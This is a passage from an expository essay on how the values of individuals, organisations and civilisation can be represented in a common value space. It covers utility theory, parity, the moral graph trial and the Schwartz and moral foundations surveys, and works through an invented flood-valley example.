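# Representing the values of individuals, groups and civilisation in a common value space

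## Optimisation targets, values and what a common value space would be

Economics, psychology, political science and ethics all study what people and groups try to achieve, but each represents it differently. An economist uses a utility function, a psychologist scores a questionnaire, and a political scientist places voters and parties on a scale from left to right. A common value space is a single set of dimensions or items in which the values of different people and groups can each have a position. With one, an analyst could compare a villager's values with a ministry's, combine many people's values into a collective judgement, and check that judgement against those people's own values.

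Representing values in a common space is harder than it sounds because people use the word "values" for several different things. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers on making AI systems act on human values, notes that researchers often do this work without specifying what they mean by the term.

### Targets, preferences, values and welfare

An optimisation target is the outcome or quantity that a person, group or system in fact tends to bring about or increase. The best evidence for a target is what happens after a disturbance. A room with a thermostat returns to 20 degrees after someone opens a window, so 20 degrees is the target, whether or not anyone in the room likes that temperature.

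A preference is a person's ranking of one thing above another, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats as a subjective comparison. People can have preferences between things they will never get to choose between, such as two prizes in a lottery, which is one reason many philosophers do not equate preference with choice. A stated preference is the ranking a person reports. A value, such as security or fairness, is broader than a preference because a person or group treats it as worth pursuing or respecting across many situations.

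Welfare is how well a person's life goes, and philosophers disagree about what it consists of. The same encyclopedia entry distinguishes views of welfare as material conditions (food, shelter, health care), as the satisfaction of a person's wishes, and as a state of mind such as happiness. Only the wish-based view ties welfare closely to preference, and its defenders usually exclude misinformed or malicious wishes.

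All four differ in the case of social media use among American students. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 college students. The researchers asked each student how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They told the students that they would later draw a dollar amount at random and offer it only to those whose answers implied they would accept it, which gave students a reason to answer honestly. The researchers then varied what everyone else on campus would do.

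| Situation over four weeks | TikTok, average | Instagram, average |
|---|---|---|
| The user quits and everyone else carries on | needs $55 | needs $47 |
| The user quits and the researchers ask other participants to quit too | needs $39 | needs $37 |
| All participants on campus quit (users' answers) | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |
| All participants on campus quit (nonusers' answers included) | would pay $43 | would pay $9 |

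The value in the top row is positive, as it would be if students simply liked the product, and about 90 per cent of users put a positive value on access. The value in the third row is negative. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, the journal article on the same experiment, concludes that the standard economic measure of consumer benefit, which holds everyone else's use constant, is positive for platforms whose existence makes these students worse off on balance by their own valuation.

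There is evidence on each of the four for Instagram. The students' behaviour keeps them on the app and in the loop, and staying in the loop is the nearest thing here to an optimisation target. When the researchers asked users why they stayed on a platform they wished they could switch off for everyone, 76 per cent of Instagram users gave fear of missing out as their main reason. Yet their stated preference was to be without the platform, with 57 per cent of Instagram users saying they would rather live in a world where it didn't exist. The underlying value is probably something like belonging, though the experiment did not measure values as such. If so, it explains both answers, because staying on the app helps users belong while their friends are there, but they would lose little if everyone left together.

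*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, reports large randomised experiments run before the 2020 US election. People who left Instagram for six weeks improved by 0.041 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, compared with people who left for only the first week. The gain is very small, and exploratory analysis suggests that women under 25 account for it. On the state-of-mind view, then, Instagram makes its users slightly worse off. On the wish-based view, the answer depends on whether we count users' wish to stay while others stay or their wish that everyone would leave.

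Those wishes are preferences over different outcomes, where an outcome includes what other people do, so neither is a mistake. Even two measures of roughly the same preference can give different results. Sixty per cent of TikTok users put a negative value on the app in the campus-wide choice, but only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without it.

### Individuals, organisations and civilisation

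Explaining the students' feeds requires looking at the company as well as the students, because the company decides what the feeds show. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young American adults designed news feeds for imagined people with stated values. Their reflections suggested that platforms keep ranking posts by engagement because it suits the platforms' incentives, not because it reflects what users value.

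An individual usually has several motives at once, and they can conflict. Someone judging designs for a new building may favour one for its sustainability and another for its looks, but still has to reach an overall ranking.

An organisation may pursue something that none of its members wants. Suppose every doctor in a hospital wants patients to get well, but budgets and promotions depend on the number of operations. The number rises, and when a new director tries to lower it, the director loses funding and it rises again. By the test of disturbance, the hospital's target is more operations, though no one there has that goal. Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* proposes treating a corporation or a state as an agent when doing so helps to explain and predict it. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) raises the possibility that networks of AI systems could inadvertently form a larger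 agent with goals distinct from those of any member, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises the same possibility for fully automated corporations.

For civilisation as a whole, "what humanity pursues" can mean what people worldwide value, which surveys try to measure, or where the global system of markets, states and technologies is heading, which one learns by watching the system. People almost everywhere could value a stable climate while the world economy continued to warm it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) gives a general reason why the two can differ. When many actors respond to one another, their behaviour can settle into any of several stable patterns, and their separate choices are not guaranteed to be wise for the group. A small example is a campus full of people using an app that the average user would pay to remove.

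A common value space has to represent individuals, groups and civilisation. Kulveit asks for a mathematics in which agents at every level are the same type of object, and rejects schemes in which individuals are agents but the outcome of their vote is a "contract". This requirement is reasonable for value spaces too, because if an analyst describes a resident by weights on values and a company by its articles of association, no one can say how far apart their values are.

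### From rankings to numbers

The simplest description of someone's preferences is a ranking. A ranking exists only if the preferences are complete and transitive. Complete means that for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Transitive means that if the person rates A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, they also rate A at least as high as C. If the list of options is finite, these two conditions guarantee that there is a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to options the person prefers.

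Such numbers represent only the order of the outcomes, so averaging them can give misleading results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example. Suppose one gamble gives even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives even chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble seems better. If the top outcome is numbered 10 instead of 5, the order stays the same, but the averages become 3 and 5, and the second gamble seems better.

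In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that asking about lotteries as well as sure things gives more informative numbers. Their theorem rests on four axioms. The first two, completeness and transitivity, now apply to lotteries too. Continuity requires that, for any bad, middling and good outcome, some lottery between the bad and the good is exactly as attractive as getting the middling one for certain. This rules out any outcome so terrible that not even a minute chance of it is acceptable. Many people who say they would never risk death for $10 would accept the small chance of being killed while crossing a road to pick up a $10 note. Independence requires that if someone rates B at least as high as A, they still do when each is mixed with the same chance of the same third thing.

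People violate independence in a predictable way, which the French economist Maurice Allais identified in the early 1950s. One version of his example uses a hundred numbered tickets, one of which is drawn at random. In the first choice, a person can take $2,400 for certain or a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many take the certain money. In the second choice, the person can take a gamble in which 34 tickets pay $2,400 or one in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, and the remaining tickets pay nothing. Many choose the chance of $2,500. The second choice is the same as the first, except that the same 66 tickets now pay nothing instead of $2,400 under both options, so independence forbids the switch. There is still disagreement about whether the people or the axiom is at fault.

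If someone's preferences do satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function u such that the person always ranks lotteries by expected utility: multiply the utility of each prize by its probability and add up the results. The encyclopedia's example is a choice of holidays. A traveller ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1. Then

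u(Bangkok) = 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam is assigned 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok gets 4, and every new number is four times the old one plus one. In general, replacing u with a·u + b, for any positive a and any b, preserves the order of all lotteries. The probabilities in a lottery add up to 1, so its expected utility changes from EU to a·EU + b. The preferences therefore do not determine the zero or the unit of the scale.

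Every such change preserves the ratios between differences. Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on both scales. "Cardiff is five times as good as Amsterdam" is true only on the second scale, so the claim is meaningless. The numbers also can't be used to compare people. Two travellers can have identical utilities for all three cities even if one would be miserable in Amsterdam and blissful in Cardiff, while the other finds both bad and Cardiff only slightly less so.

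### What a value space adds

A utility function records only how good an outcome is for someone, while a value space also keeps some of the reasons. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) builds a value space in steps. It begins with a list of labels for values, such as comfort, speed and economy for a choice of train routes. A grounding then gives each label a meaning in that setting by ranking the routes according to how far they serve that value. Finally, each traveller has a value system, an overall ranking of the routes that combines the separate scores, for example by giving each value a weight.

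*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a society using one shared grounding, several value systems, and a rule that assigns each person to one of those value systems. The shared grounding makes the value systems comparable. Without it, "comfort" could mean legroom to one traveller and silence to another, and equal weights on comfort would not show that they agree.

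Other value spaces contain no options. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) scores people on ten dimensions from Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, using the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire. It places large language models in the same space and measures their distance from human groups. A position in that space shows what someone endorses in general, but it does not yield a choice between train routes until somebody adds a grounding.

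How much a common value space must contain depends on its use. Describing values requires only positions in the space. Predicting behaviour requires the targets people actually pursue, including those they would disown. Negotiators need to know what each party would give up in exchange for what, but they can often reach a deal without judging whose gain is larger. Public decisions also require a rule for combining the parties' values. Anyone specifying the values an AI system should serve must also specify whose values count. Korinek and Balwit's *Aligned with Whom?* distinguishes a system that accomplishes its operator's goals from one whose effects on the wider society are also acceptable.

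That last use goes beyond measurement. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, objects that the usual description of AI alignment does not settle whose values are, or ought to be, the target. A perfect survey would supply evidence about whose values are the target, but whose values ought to be the target also requires an argument. The utility axioms do not provide one. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out, expected utility theory does not specify which preferences are acceptable. A man who wants his neighbour's ruin above all else can satisfy every axiom. An accurate description of his values should include that wish, but whoever makes the decision may still refuse to count it.

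### A valley that floods

An invented example illustrates these distinctions. A river valley floods every few years, and there are four options. A dam upstream (D) would hold back high water. Wetland restoration (W) would let the river spread over former marshland and slow down. Relocation (R) would move households off the flood plain. The last option is to do nothing (N) and live with the floods.

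Ana, Ben and Chloe live there. A water company supplies the valley and would operate the dam. A national government, which answers mainly to voters who live elsewhere, would pay most of the cost. The three residents can fill in a questionnaire about security, nature or attachment to place. An analyst studying the company or the government would also have to watch what it does, because a mission statement or manifesto may be a poor guide to its values.

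The five parties could give safety the same weight but ground it differently, and so still disagree about the dam. One might count the floods it prevents in an ordinary decade, while another thinks of it failing once in a century. Choosing these five parties is already a judgement about who counts, because it leaves out the towns downstream, which a dam or a wetland would also affect, and everyone who will live in the valley after Ana, Ben and Chloe.

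## Choosing the form: rankings, utilities, weights on values, or reasons in words

Before an analyst can compare the five parties in the valley, somebody has to decide what to record about each. Suppose Ana ranks the dam first, then the wetland, then relocation, then doing nothing. That ranking would be enough for a referendum. But if the engineers proposed a fifth option, such as a smaller dam plus a warning system, it would be little help, because it doesn't show why she put the dam first.

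### Rankings, utilities and weights

A ranking stores only an order. An analyst can use Ana's ranking to find her favourite on any shortlist of the four options, or use everyone's rankings to check whether the whole valley prefers one option to another. Ana's ranking leaves out her reasons and the strength of her preferences. Asking her to rank more things would not help much. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that a list of comparisons between whole courses of events would take up far too much space and still give little guidance in a new situation.

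A utility function adds information about risk. Suppose Ana's utilities are 1 for a working dam, 0.7 for the wetland and 0 for doing nothing. Then she should back the dam over the wetland as long as the chance that the project fails and leaves the valley as it is stays below 30 per cent. These numbers contain no reasons either, and without some restriction they can fit any behaviour. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, a sensible utility function might rate apples above oranges, but a function that gives its highest value to exactly that sequence of purchases fits equally well.

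AI researchers often restrict the function by scoring each moment separately with a reward function and adding up the scores. This makes it hard to represent the wish to keep a promise, unless the description of each moment includes earlier promises. If the government promised Chloe that it would never move her, a score based only on the present state of the valley would leave out part of what is wrong with relocation.

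Weights on named values, as in the train-route example, keep some of the reasons. Once someone has judged how safe the smaller dam is and how it affects the river, we can calculate its weighted total. But the weights also fix the rate of exchange between values. If Ana's weights are 0.6 for safety and 0.3 for nature, one point of safety always makes up for two points of nature, whether the valley has miles of marsh or only one pond left.

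### The case against preferences as the basic unit

*Beyond Preferences*, by the AI researcher Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, objects to building on preferences at all. "She prefers A to B" can mean that she tends to choose A, that she likes A more, or that she judges A better all things considered, and the ordering is the same in each case. People's reasons are richer than an ordering, since they involve concepts such as health and beauty, which philosophers call "thick" because they both describe and evaluate a thing.

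Ana could rank the original four options the same way for different reasons, and those reasons matter when the options change. A warning system with an evacuation service might suit her even better than the dam if she wants the dam because her mother could not get upstairs in a flood, but it would be useless to her if she wants the dam because her brother would get work building it.

Weights on named values only partly answer this objection, because an analyst often cannot tell how an option scores on a value by looking at the option alone. Judging whether a research paper is novel requires comparing it with what the field already knows, and judging whether an action is helpful requires working out what the other person was trying to do. Zhi-Xuan and co-authors therefore suggest modelling a decision in three stages: a person evaluates the options by each value separately, combines those evaluations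 into one ordering as far as possible, and then acts. The paper offers this as a framework for future models and does not test it.

The words "as far as possible" allow for values that may not trade at any fixed rate. The paper's example is someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option, yet not regard them as equally good. A utility function cannot represent that, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is higher. The paper also cites experiments that found such incomplete preferences in real people.

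Preferences can still be useful. Zhi-Xuan and co-authors accept that people are usually willing to trade off their values within a narrow task, and that a utility function can therefore represent what they want there. The AI ethics institute IEAI (2026) says preference-based methods are practical because they let practitioners score options using preferences people have actually expressed.

### Incommensurability and parity

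Two values are incommensurable if there is no common unit for measuring both. They may still allow comparisons. For example, saving a whole village clearly matters more than saving one reed bed. Two options are incomparable if no comparison between them holds. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can also be "on a par", a possibility most theories leave out. Such options are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good.

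The case begins with the small-improvement argument, which Chang (2002) takes from earlier philosophers and defends in *The Possibility of Parity*. A career in corporate law and a career in philosophy could be described so that neither seems better than the other. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary makes the legal career better than it was, but does not seem to make it better than the philosophical one. If the two original careers had been equally good, any improvement to one would have made it better than the other. So they were not equally good, and neither was better. No utility function u can fit these judgements, because if neither original career is better, then u(law) = u(philosophy), and since u(law + $1,000) > u(law), it follows that u(law + $1,000) > u(philosophy).

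Chang uses a case about taste to answer the objection that we just don't know which career is better. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and judges that neither tastes better to them. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better to them than the first cup of tea, but still not better than the coffee. Ignorance is a less plausible explanation here, because it is hard to see what fact about their own taste this person is missing.

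Careers are different, because nobody has that kind of authority over which career is better. Chang's argument for such cases does not rely on judging any particular pair. She starts with a legal career so badly paid that it is worse than the philosophical one, and raises the salary a dollar at a time until it is better. It seems incredible that a single dollar could take it from worse to better, so at some salary it must be neither. It can't be exactly equal at that salary either, because then fifty cents less would make it worse and fifty cents more would make it better, and a single dollar would have taken it from worse to better.

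This resembles the old puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet the heap eventually disappears. Chang denies that the arguments depend on vagueness in the same way, but the resemblance is even closer in the next step, from "not better, worse or equal" to "on a par". That step uses a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and gets slightly worse, in one respect at a time, until it reaches someone dreadful. Mozart is clearly more creative than the dreadful sculptor, so the two are comparable. If one small change in one respect can't make comparable things incomparable, Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) objects that this argument exploits the vagueness of "is comparable with".

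An analyst can choose a form without settling that dispute. The record needs to allow two options to be left unranked whether they are on a par, incomparable, or ranked in a way nobody knows. The explanation does affect what to do next, because more information could reveal an unknown ranking but might do nothing if the options are on a par.

### Sets of utility functions, and whether choices fill the gaps

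One way to represent gaps in a person's preferences is to give the person several utility functions and count an option as preferred only if every function ranks it higher. Suppose Ben cares about safety and nature, but is sure only that safety deserves a weight between 0.4 and 0.7, with nature getting the rest.

| Option | Safety | Nature | Total if safety has weight 0.4 | Total if safety has weight 0.7 |
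|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | 8 | 2 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Wetland | 4 | 7 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Wetland with extra habitat | 4 | 7.5 | 6.1 | 5.05 |
| Do nothing | 1 | 4 | 2.8 | 1.9 |

At every weight in the range, the other three options rank above doing nothing, and the improved wetland ranks above the plain one. The dam ranks above both wetlands at one end of the range and below both at the other, so Ben has no preference between the dam and either wetland. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument. An analyst can rule out doing nothing without forcing Ben to name a precise weight, but cannot compute which option is best. Gaps like this also make it harder to combine Ben's preferences with other people's.

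Many economists would reply that the gap closes when Ben votes. If he picks the dam, he has revealed how he trades safety against nature, even if he says he can't compare them. Gaps are also said to be irrational because they leave people open to exploitation. Suppose Ben has been promised the improved wetland. He is offered the dam instead and accepts, since he doesn't prefer either. He is then offered the plain wetland in place of the dam, and accepts again. After two trades he didn't mind, he has something he considers worse than what he started with.

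*Beyond Preferences* describes a way to avoid this loss that the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed and Petersen later formalised. Ben only has to refuse any option he likes less than one he has already turned down. After swapping the improved wetland for the dam, he would therefore refuse to swap the dam for the plain wetland. He now has to remember his past choices, but he doesn't have to rank the dam against the wetland.

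Every decision involves some trade-off, as the reply from choice holds, but the trade-off doesn't necessarily reveal a stable weight. If Ben votes for the dam over the plain wetland, he has acted like someone who gives safety a weight above about 0.56. He may instead have had no settled weight and picked an option because the ballot required it. If so, an analyst who applied 0.56 to his next decision would be inventing a preference for him. Repeated choices with small improvements to the options would be better evidence. If half a point of extra habitat reliably changes his vote, a single utility function is enough to represent his preferences.

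### Written principles and thick models of value

Most people, if asked for their values, would write them down. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) call such records "values-as-text" in *Full-Stack Alignment*. They include corporate mission statements and the lists of principles that some AI companies use to train their models. Text can express almost anything, and anyone can read it. But it usually doesn't show how the principles fit together, so a person or a language model has to interpret them before anything follows from them. Suppose an AI system has the instruction "be helpful", and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Being helpful could mean giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas without giving the answers.

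Edelman and colleagues also worry about slogans, because someone who writes "Family Values" may be describing what they care about or showing which side they are on. The paper argues from examples and does not measure how inconsistently today's models interpret such principles, so the size of the problem is unknown. It exempts law from the criticism because law has precedents and procedures for interpretation. This suggests that one way to improve written principles is to store them with rulings on past cases.

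Their criticism of preferences overlaps with that of *Beyond Preferences*, but the two papers share authors, so the agreement is not independent support. They add that a preference ordering mixes values with everything else that affects behaviour. Someone who puts career before relationships has the same ordering whether the cause is ambition or pressure from others. Economists have tried to filter out choices made under addiction or misinformation, but they must first judge which influences are distortions, and they can't determine that from the preferences themselves.

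Their alternative is what they call "thick models of value", a family of representations that restrict what can count as a value without saying which values are correct. They compare this to a grammar, and describe four kinds of restriction:

- **Subject or format.** A model might admit only criteria that people regard as part of living well. "Acquiring wealth" would then drop out, as a means to something else.
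- **Connection to practice.** A rule counts as a norm only if a community really accepts it or uses it to cooperate.
- **Fitness.** Honesty qualifies because it proves useful from many people's standpoints and in many situations, which a passing taste does not.
- **Improvement.** A new value must correct an error or omission in an old one, or explain how to balance two that conflict. Respect for the person one is talking to, for example, might explain when honesty should outweigh tact.

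A grammar of this kind is not entirely neutral. For example, a family that has just lost everything in a flood may see wealth as more than a means, and an analyst who removes it from their values is overruling them.

"Full-stack alignment" means jointly aligning AI systems and institutions with what people value. It addresses the loss of information as values pass from individuals to companies and markets. A recommender system reduces a user's wish for connection to an engagement figure, which becomes a count of daily users for the company and then quarterly revenue in the market. If every level used the same structured record, the user's original reason could be preserved. Edelman and colleagues imagine, for instance, an intermediary that bargains for thousands of consumers and pays suppliers according to how much they have improved those consumers' lives, judged by the consumers' own values.

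This would give people and institutions a common form only in the sense that the water company's rules could retain what Chloe cares about. A company doesn't live well or badly, so a definition of values as parts of living well can't describe what the company itself pursues. If it is pursuing higher water sales, a utility function fitted to its behaviour would describe that better than any record of reasons. Edelman and colleagues list "still mostly theoretical" among the problems with thick models. The intermediary, negotiating agents and fast democratic regulators they describe are all proposals. Their main worked example is the moral graph.

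### The moral graph and its trial

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) introduces the moral graph, a way to collect values from many people and use them to guide a language model. The paper defines a value more narrowly than usual, as a set of things a person pays attention to, for more than practical reasons, when making a choice. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open, which is a practical concern, and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk, which reflects a value.

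The process begins with a question that someone might ask a chatbot. In the trial, participants picked one of three: a Christian girl asking whether to have an abortion, a parent asking how to handle a son who won't do his homework, or a user asking which weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 carried. Another chatbot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4, then interviews the participant about what a good answer should take into account. If the participant offers a slogan, the chatbot asks about a real choice they made and what they paid attention to when making it.

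The chatbot writes a values card from the interview, with a title, a short summary and a list of the things the person attends to. The cards distinguish values that share a name. For example, two people may both value honesty, but one means matching claims to the evidence and the other means speaking from the heart even when it is risky. When a new card closely matches an existing one, the system shows the participant the existing card and asks how well it fits.

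A language model then extracts contexts from the original questions. These are short descriptions, such as "when advising someone in distress", that allow a value to take priority in one context without taking priority everywhere.

Participants then judge which values are wiser. Value A is wiser than value B in a context if someone who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B there, because A clarifies what mattered about B or balances it with other concerns. GPT-4 writes a story about a person who moves from one value to another, and participants say whether that person became wiser. If a majority agrees, the graph gets a link from the first value to the second. In the parenting case, participants agreed that moving from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity made the person wiser, since both values aim at a sense of achievement.

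Finally, PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages, finds the leading values in each context. A value scores highly if other high-scoring values link to it. So if some people judge A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A, the first group's judgement also counts towards D.

*OpenAI x DFT*, an early report on the project by the Meaning Alignment Institute, describes the trial, which OpenAI funded. The 500 participants were representative of Americans by age, sex and political affiliation. They took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a values card. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 links, with only one small cycle, a loop in which each value counts as wiser than the one before.

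About 89 per cent of participants said the process represented them well. The paper's abstract also reports that 89 per cent thought the graph was fair, but that figure comes from a narrower question. The researchers showed each participant their own value beside one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and asked whether theirs was in a fair position. Their agreement is encouraging, but few participants can have been judging the graph as a whole.

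Some evidence suggests that the cards apply beyond the question that produced them. Participants endorsed cards from other scenarios about as often as cards from their own (38.3 and 38.2 per cent of the time). The researchers also looked at 60 interviews from the abortion scenario in which the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these interviews, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top under PageRank as more links came in, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the graph can be used to find expertise without anyone naming the experts in advance, though it is one value in one scenario.

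One interview, which the paper prints in full, shows that a card can leave out part of a participant's value. A participant who had called abortion murder received a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that she could not encourage people to follow other religions, and after two attempts to reassure her, she accepted the card "only with fellow Christians". The printed card omits this limit, which for her was part of the value, and so makes her seem more tolerant than she was.

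A more general weakness is that GPT-4 wrote the stories, and the researchers designed them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. Showing some participants the same change in reverse would help test this. The trial also took place in only one country, and the method doesn't resolve conflicts that are really about power, where one side must lose.

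The trial showed that a short interview and some voting can produce a structured record that most participants accept. It did not show that a model trained on the record behaves better, because Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet finished training one. In *Wise AI*, Klingefjord set out a plan to fine-tune an open model on this kind of data and have crowd workers evaluate it.

### Matching the form to the purpose

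The forms can mostly be converted in only one direction. Weights and scores give a utility function, which gives a ranking, but no one can recover Ana's reasons from her ranking. An analyst who expects the options to change should therefore record reasons and scores first, then derive the simpler forms when they are needed for a decision.

| Purpose in the valley | Suitable form | What the analyst records | What is missing |
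|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a referendum on the four options | Ranking | Each resident's order of D, W, R and N | How much residents care, and why |
| Decide whether to back a dam project that may fall through | Utility function | The chance of failure each party would accept | Reasons, and any gaps in the ranking |
| Assess a redesigned dam | Weights on named values | Each party's weights, and a score for the new design on each value | Any change in the rate of exchange as marsh becomes scarce |
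| Rule out bad options before settling hard trade-offs | Set of utility functions | The range of weights each party accepts | A choice among the options that remain |
| Tell the water company how to run the dam | Written principles with past rulings | For example, "warn residents before releasing water" | An answer to conflicts that no ruling covers |
| Design a relocation scheme that Chloe might accept | Structured record of reasons | What she pays attention to when she calls the valley home | How much safety she would give up to stay |

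## Measuring individuals' values by asking them

To fill in most of these records, an analyst has to ask Ana, Ben and Chloe what matters to them. Asking whether they value security is not much use, because nearly everyone does. Researchers therefore either ask people to rate many values and compare each rating with the person's other ratings, or make people choose between values.

### Schwartz's theory of basic values

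The most widely used questionnaires come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Earlier psychologists' lists of values were more or less arbitrary. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (2021), Schwartz derives his list from what human survival requires: meeting bodily needs, coordinating with other people, and keeping groups going. Since everyone faces these requirements, he expects people in every culture to recognise the values.

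Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. The same action can often serve two neighbouring values, such as power and achievement. Values on opposite sides, such as power and universalism (concern for all people and for nature), usually conflict. The circle is continuous, like a colour wheel, so researchers can divide it into four broad values, ten basic ones or nineteen narrow ones.

Each item in the newer questionnaires describes a person, and respondents say how much that person is like them, on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". The questionnaires never use the word "values", and people who have never put their values into words can still answer. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) presents a 20-item version that the European Social Survey adopted for its 2025–26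 round. The table gives one item for each of the ten values, in order around the circle.

| Value | "It is important to this person…" | Broad group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | to make their own decisions about their life | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | to have all sorts of new experiences | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | to enjoy life's pleasures | Between openness and self-enhancement |
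| Achievement | to be very successful | Self-enhancement |
| Power | to be wealthy | Self-enhancement |
| Security | to be personally safe and secure | Conservation |
| Conformity | never to violate rules or regulations | Conservation |
| Tradition | to follow traditions | Conservation |
| Benevolence | to help the people close to them | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | to protect the natural environment | Self-transcendence |

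To turn the answers into coordinates, researchers average a person's ratings for each value. Some people give high ratings to everything, so researchers then subtract the person's average across all items, a step they call centring:

centred score = score for the value − the person's average across all items.

Suppose Ana averages 6 for security, 5 for universalism and 5 overall, while Ben averages 5, 4 and 4. Centring subtracts each person's overall average from their scores, so both score 1 for security and 0 for universalism. GESIS, a German social science institute, recommends centred scores for comparing people's priorities. Schwartz, whom Borg and Bardi quote, favours centring because trade-offs between values influence behaviour, so researchers should measure relative importance.

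But if Ana really cares more than Ben about everything, centring erases the difference. It also makes each score depend on her answers to every item. Suppose a flood raises Ana's ratings on the two security items from 4 to 6, and she answers the other 18 as before. Her overall average rises by 0.2, so her centred scores for the other nine values fall by 0.2, though she cares about them as much as ever. Centred scores show only how much she cares about each value relative to the others.

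### Evidence for the circle

Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) tested the order using answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups to a 57-item questionnaire, which has three items for each of the 19 narrow values. They mapped the values, placing two values nearer each other the more closely they rose and fell together from person to person. On the map for all groups combined, the 19 values fell in exactly the predicted order. Schwartz had already revised the items several times, which makes this a little less surprising, but a match is still striking when 19 values can be arranged around a circle in trillions of ways.

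They then compared each group's own map with the combined one. All 49 groups matched it closely along one dimension, and 40 did along the other. Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly did not match it along that second dimension. Strack and Dobewall's *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries* describes the pattern in those countries as an ellipse, which would mean that values oppose each other less strongly along one dimension than along the other.

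The questionnaires measure some values much better than others. If three items measure the same value, a person should rate them similarly. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of this consistency, is close to 1 when people do. Fifteen of the 19 values reached a modest alpha of 0.6 in at least 41 groups, but humility reached it in only four. In German answers to an older 21-item version, GESIS estimates a correlation of 0.98 between power and achievement, which means this version barely separates the two.

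In the same German data, supposedly opposed values often seem to be unrelated. Before centring, power and universalism correlated at −0.20, and security and self-direction at 0.08. Centring makes the opposition look sharper, partly because raising one score automatically lowers the other centred scores.

These correlations are also between people's ratings, so they can't show whether two values conflict in a particular decision. Security and self-direction lie on opposite sides of the circle, but a grant that let Chloe decide how to flood-proof her house would serve both.

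Schwartz's scores help predict behaviour. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* reports that the 57-item questionnaire accounted for more of the differences in people's prosocial behaviour, mental health and environmental behaviour than two rival measures did.

### Moral foundations

Schwartz's questionnaires cover what people want from life in general, whereas moral foundations questionnaires cover what they consider right and wrong. The original version measures how much people value care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. *Morality beyond the WEIRD* (2023), which draws on data from 25 populations, presents a revised version that splits fairness into equality and proportionality. In the valley, someone who stresses equality might want the same compensation for every household, while someone who stresses proportionality might want more for those who worked on the flood defences.

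Answers to the questionnaires also differ by political orientation. According to *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, progressives put care and especially equality first, while conservatives treat all six foundations as important.

The original five-part structure has weaker support than Schwartz's circle. *Remapping the foundations of morality* reports that no earlier study found a satisfactory statistical fit. In the founding study, with 34,476 mostly Western respondents, one common index of fit was 0.824, below the 0.95 researchers usually want. The fit may be poor partly because the questionnaire mixes two formats. Some items ask how relevant a consideration is to the respondent's moral judgements, and others ask how far the respondent agrees with a moral statement. *Measuring Morality* (Wormley, Scott and colleagues, 2023) found a much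 better fit in data from 464,229 people after allowing for the two formats.

*The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* finds support for five foundations in 30 societies, but also finds that individual questionnaire items relate to the foundations differently in Western and non-Western societies. The foundations are useful for describing moral disagreements within a population, but an analyst should check that the five-factor structure holds in that population before treating the scores as coordinates.

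### Making people choose

Chloe can give the top rating to safety, nature and attachment to place, even if no flood scheme offers all three. Questions that force her to trade them off against each other prevent this.

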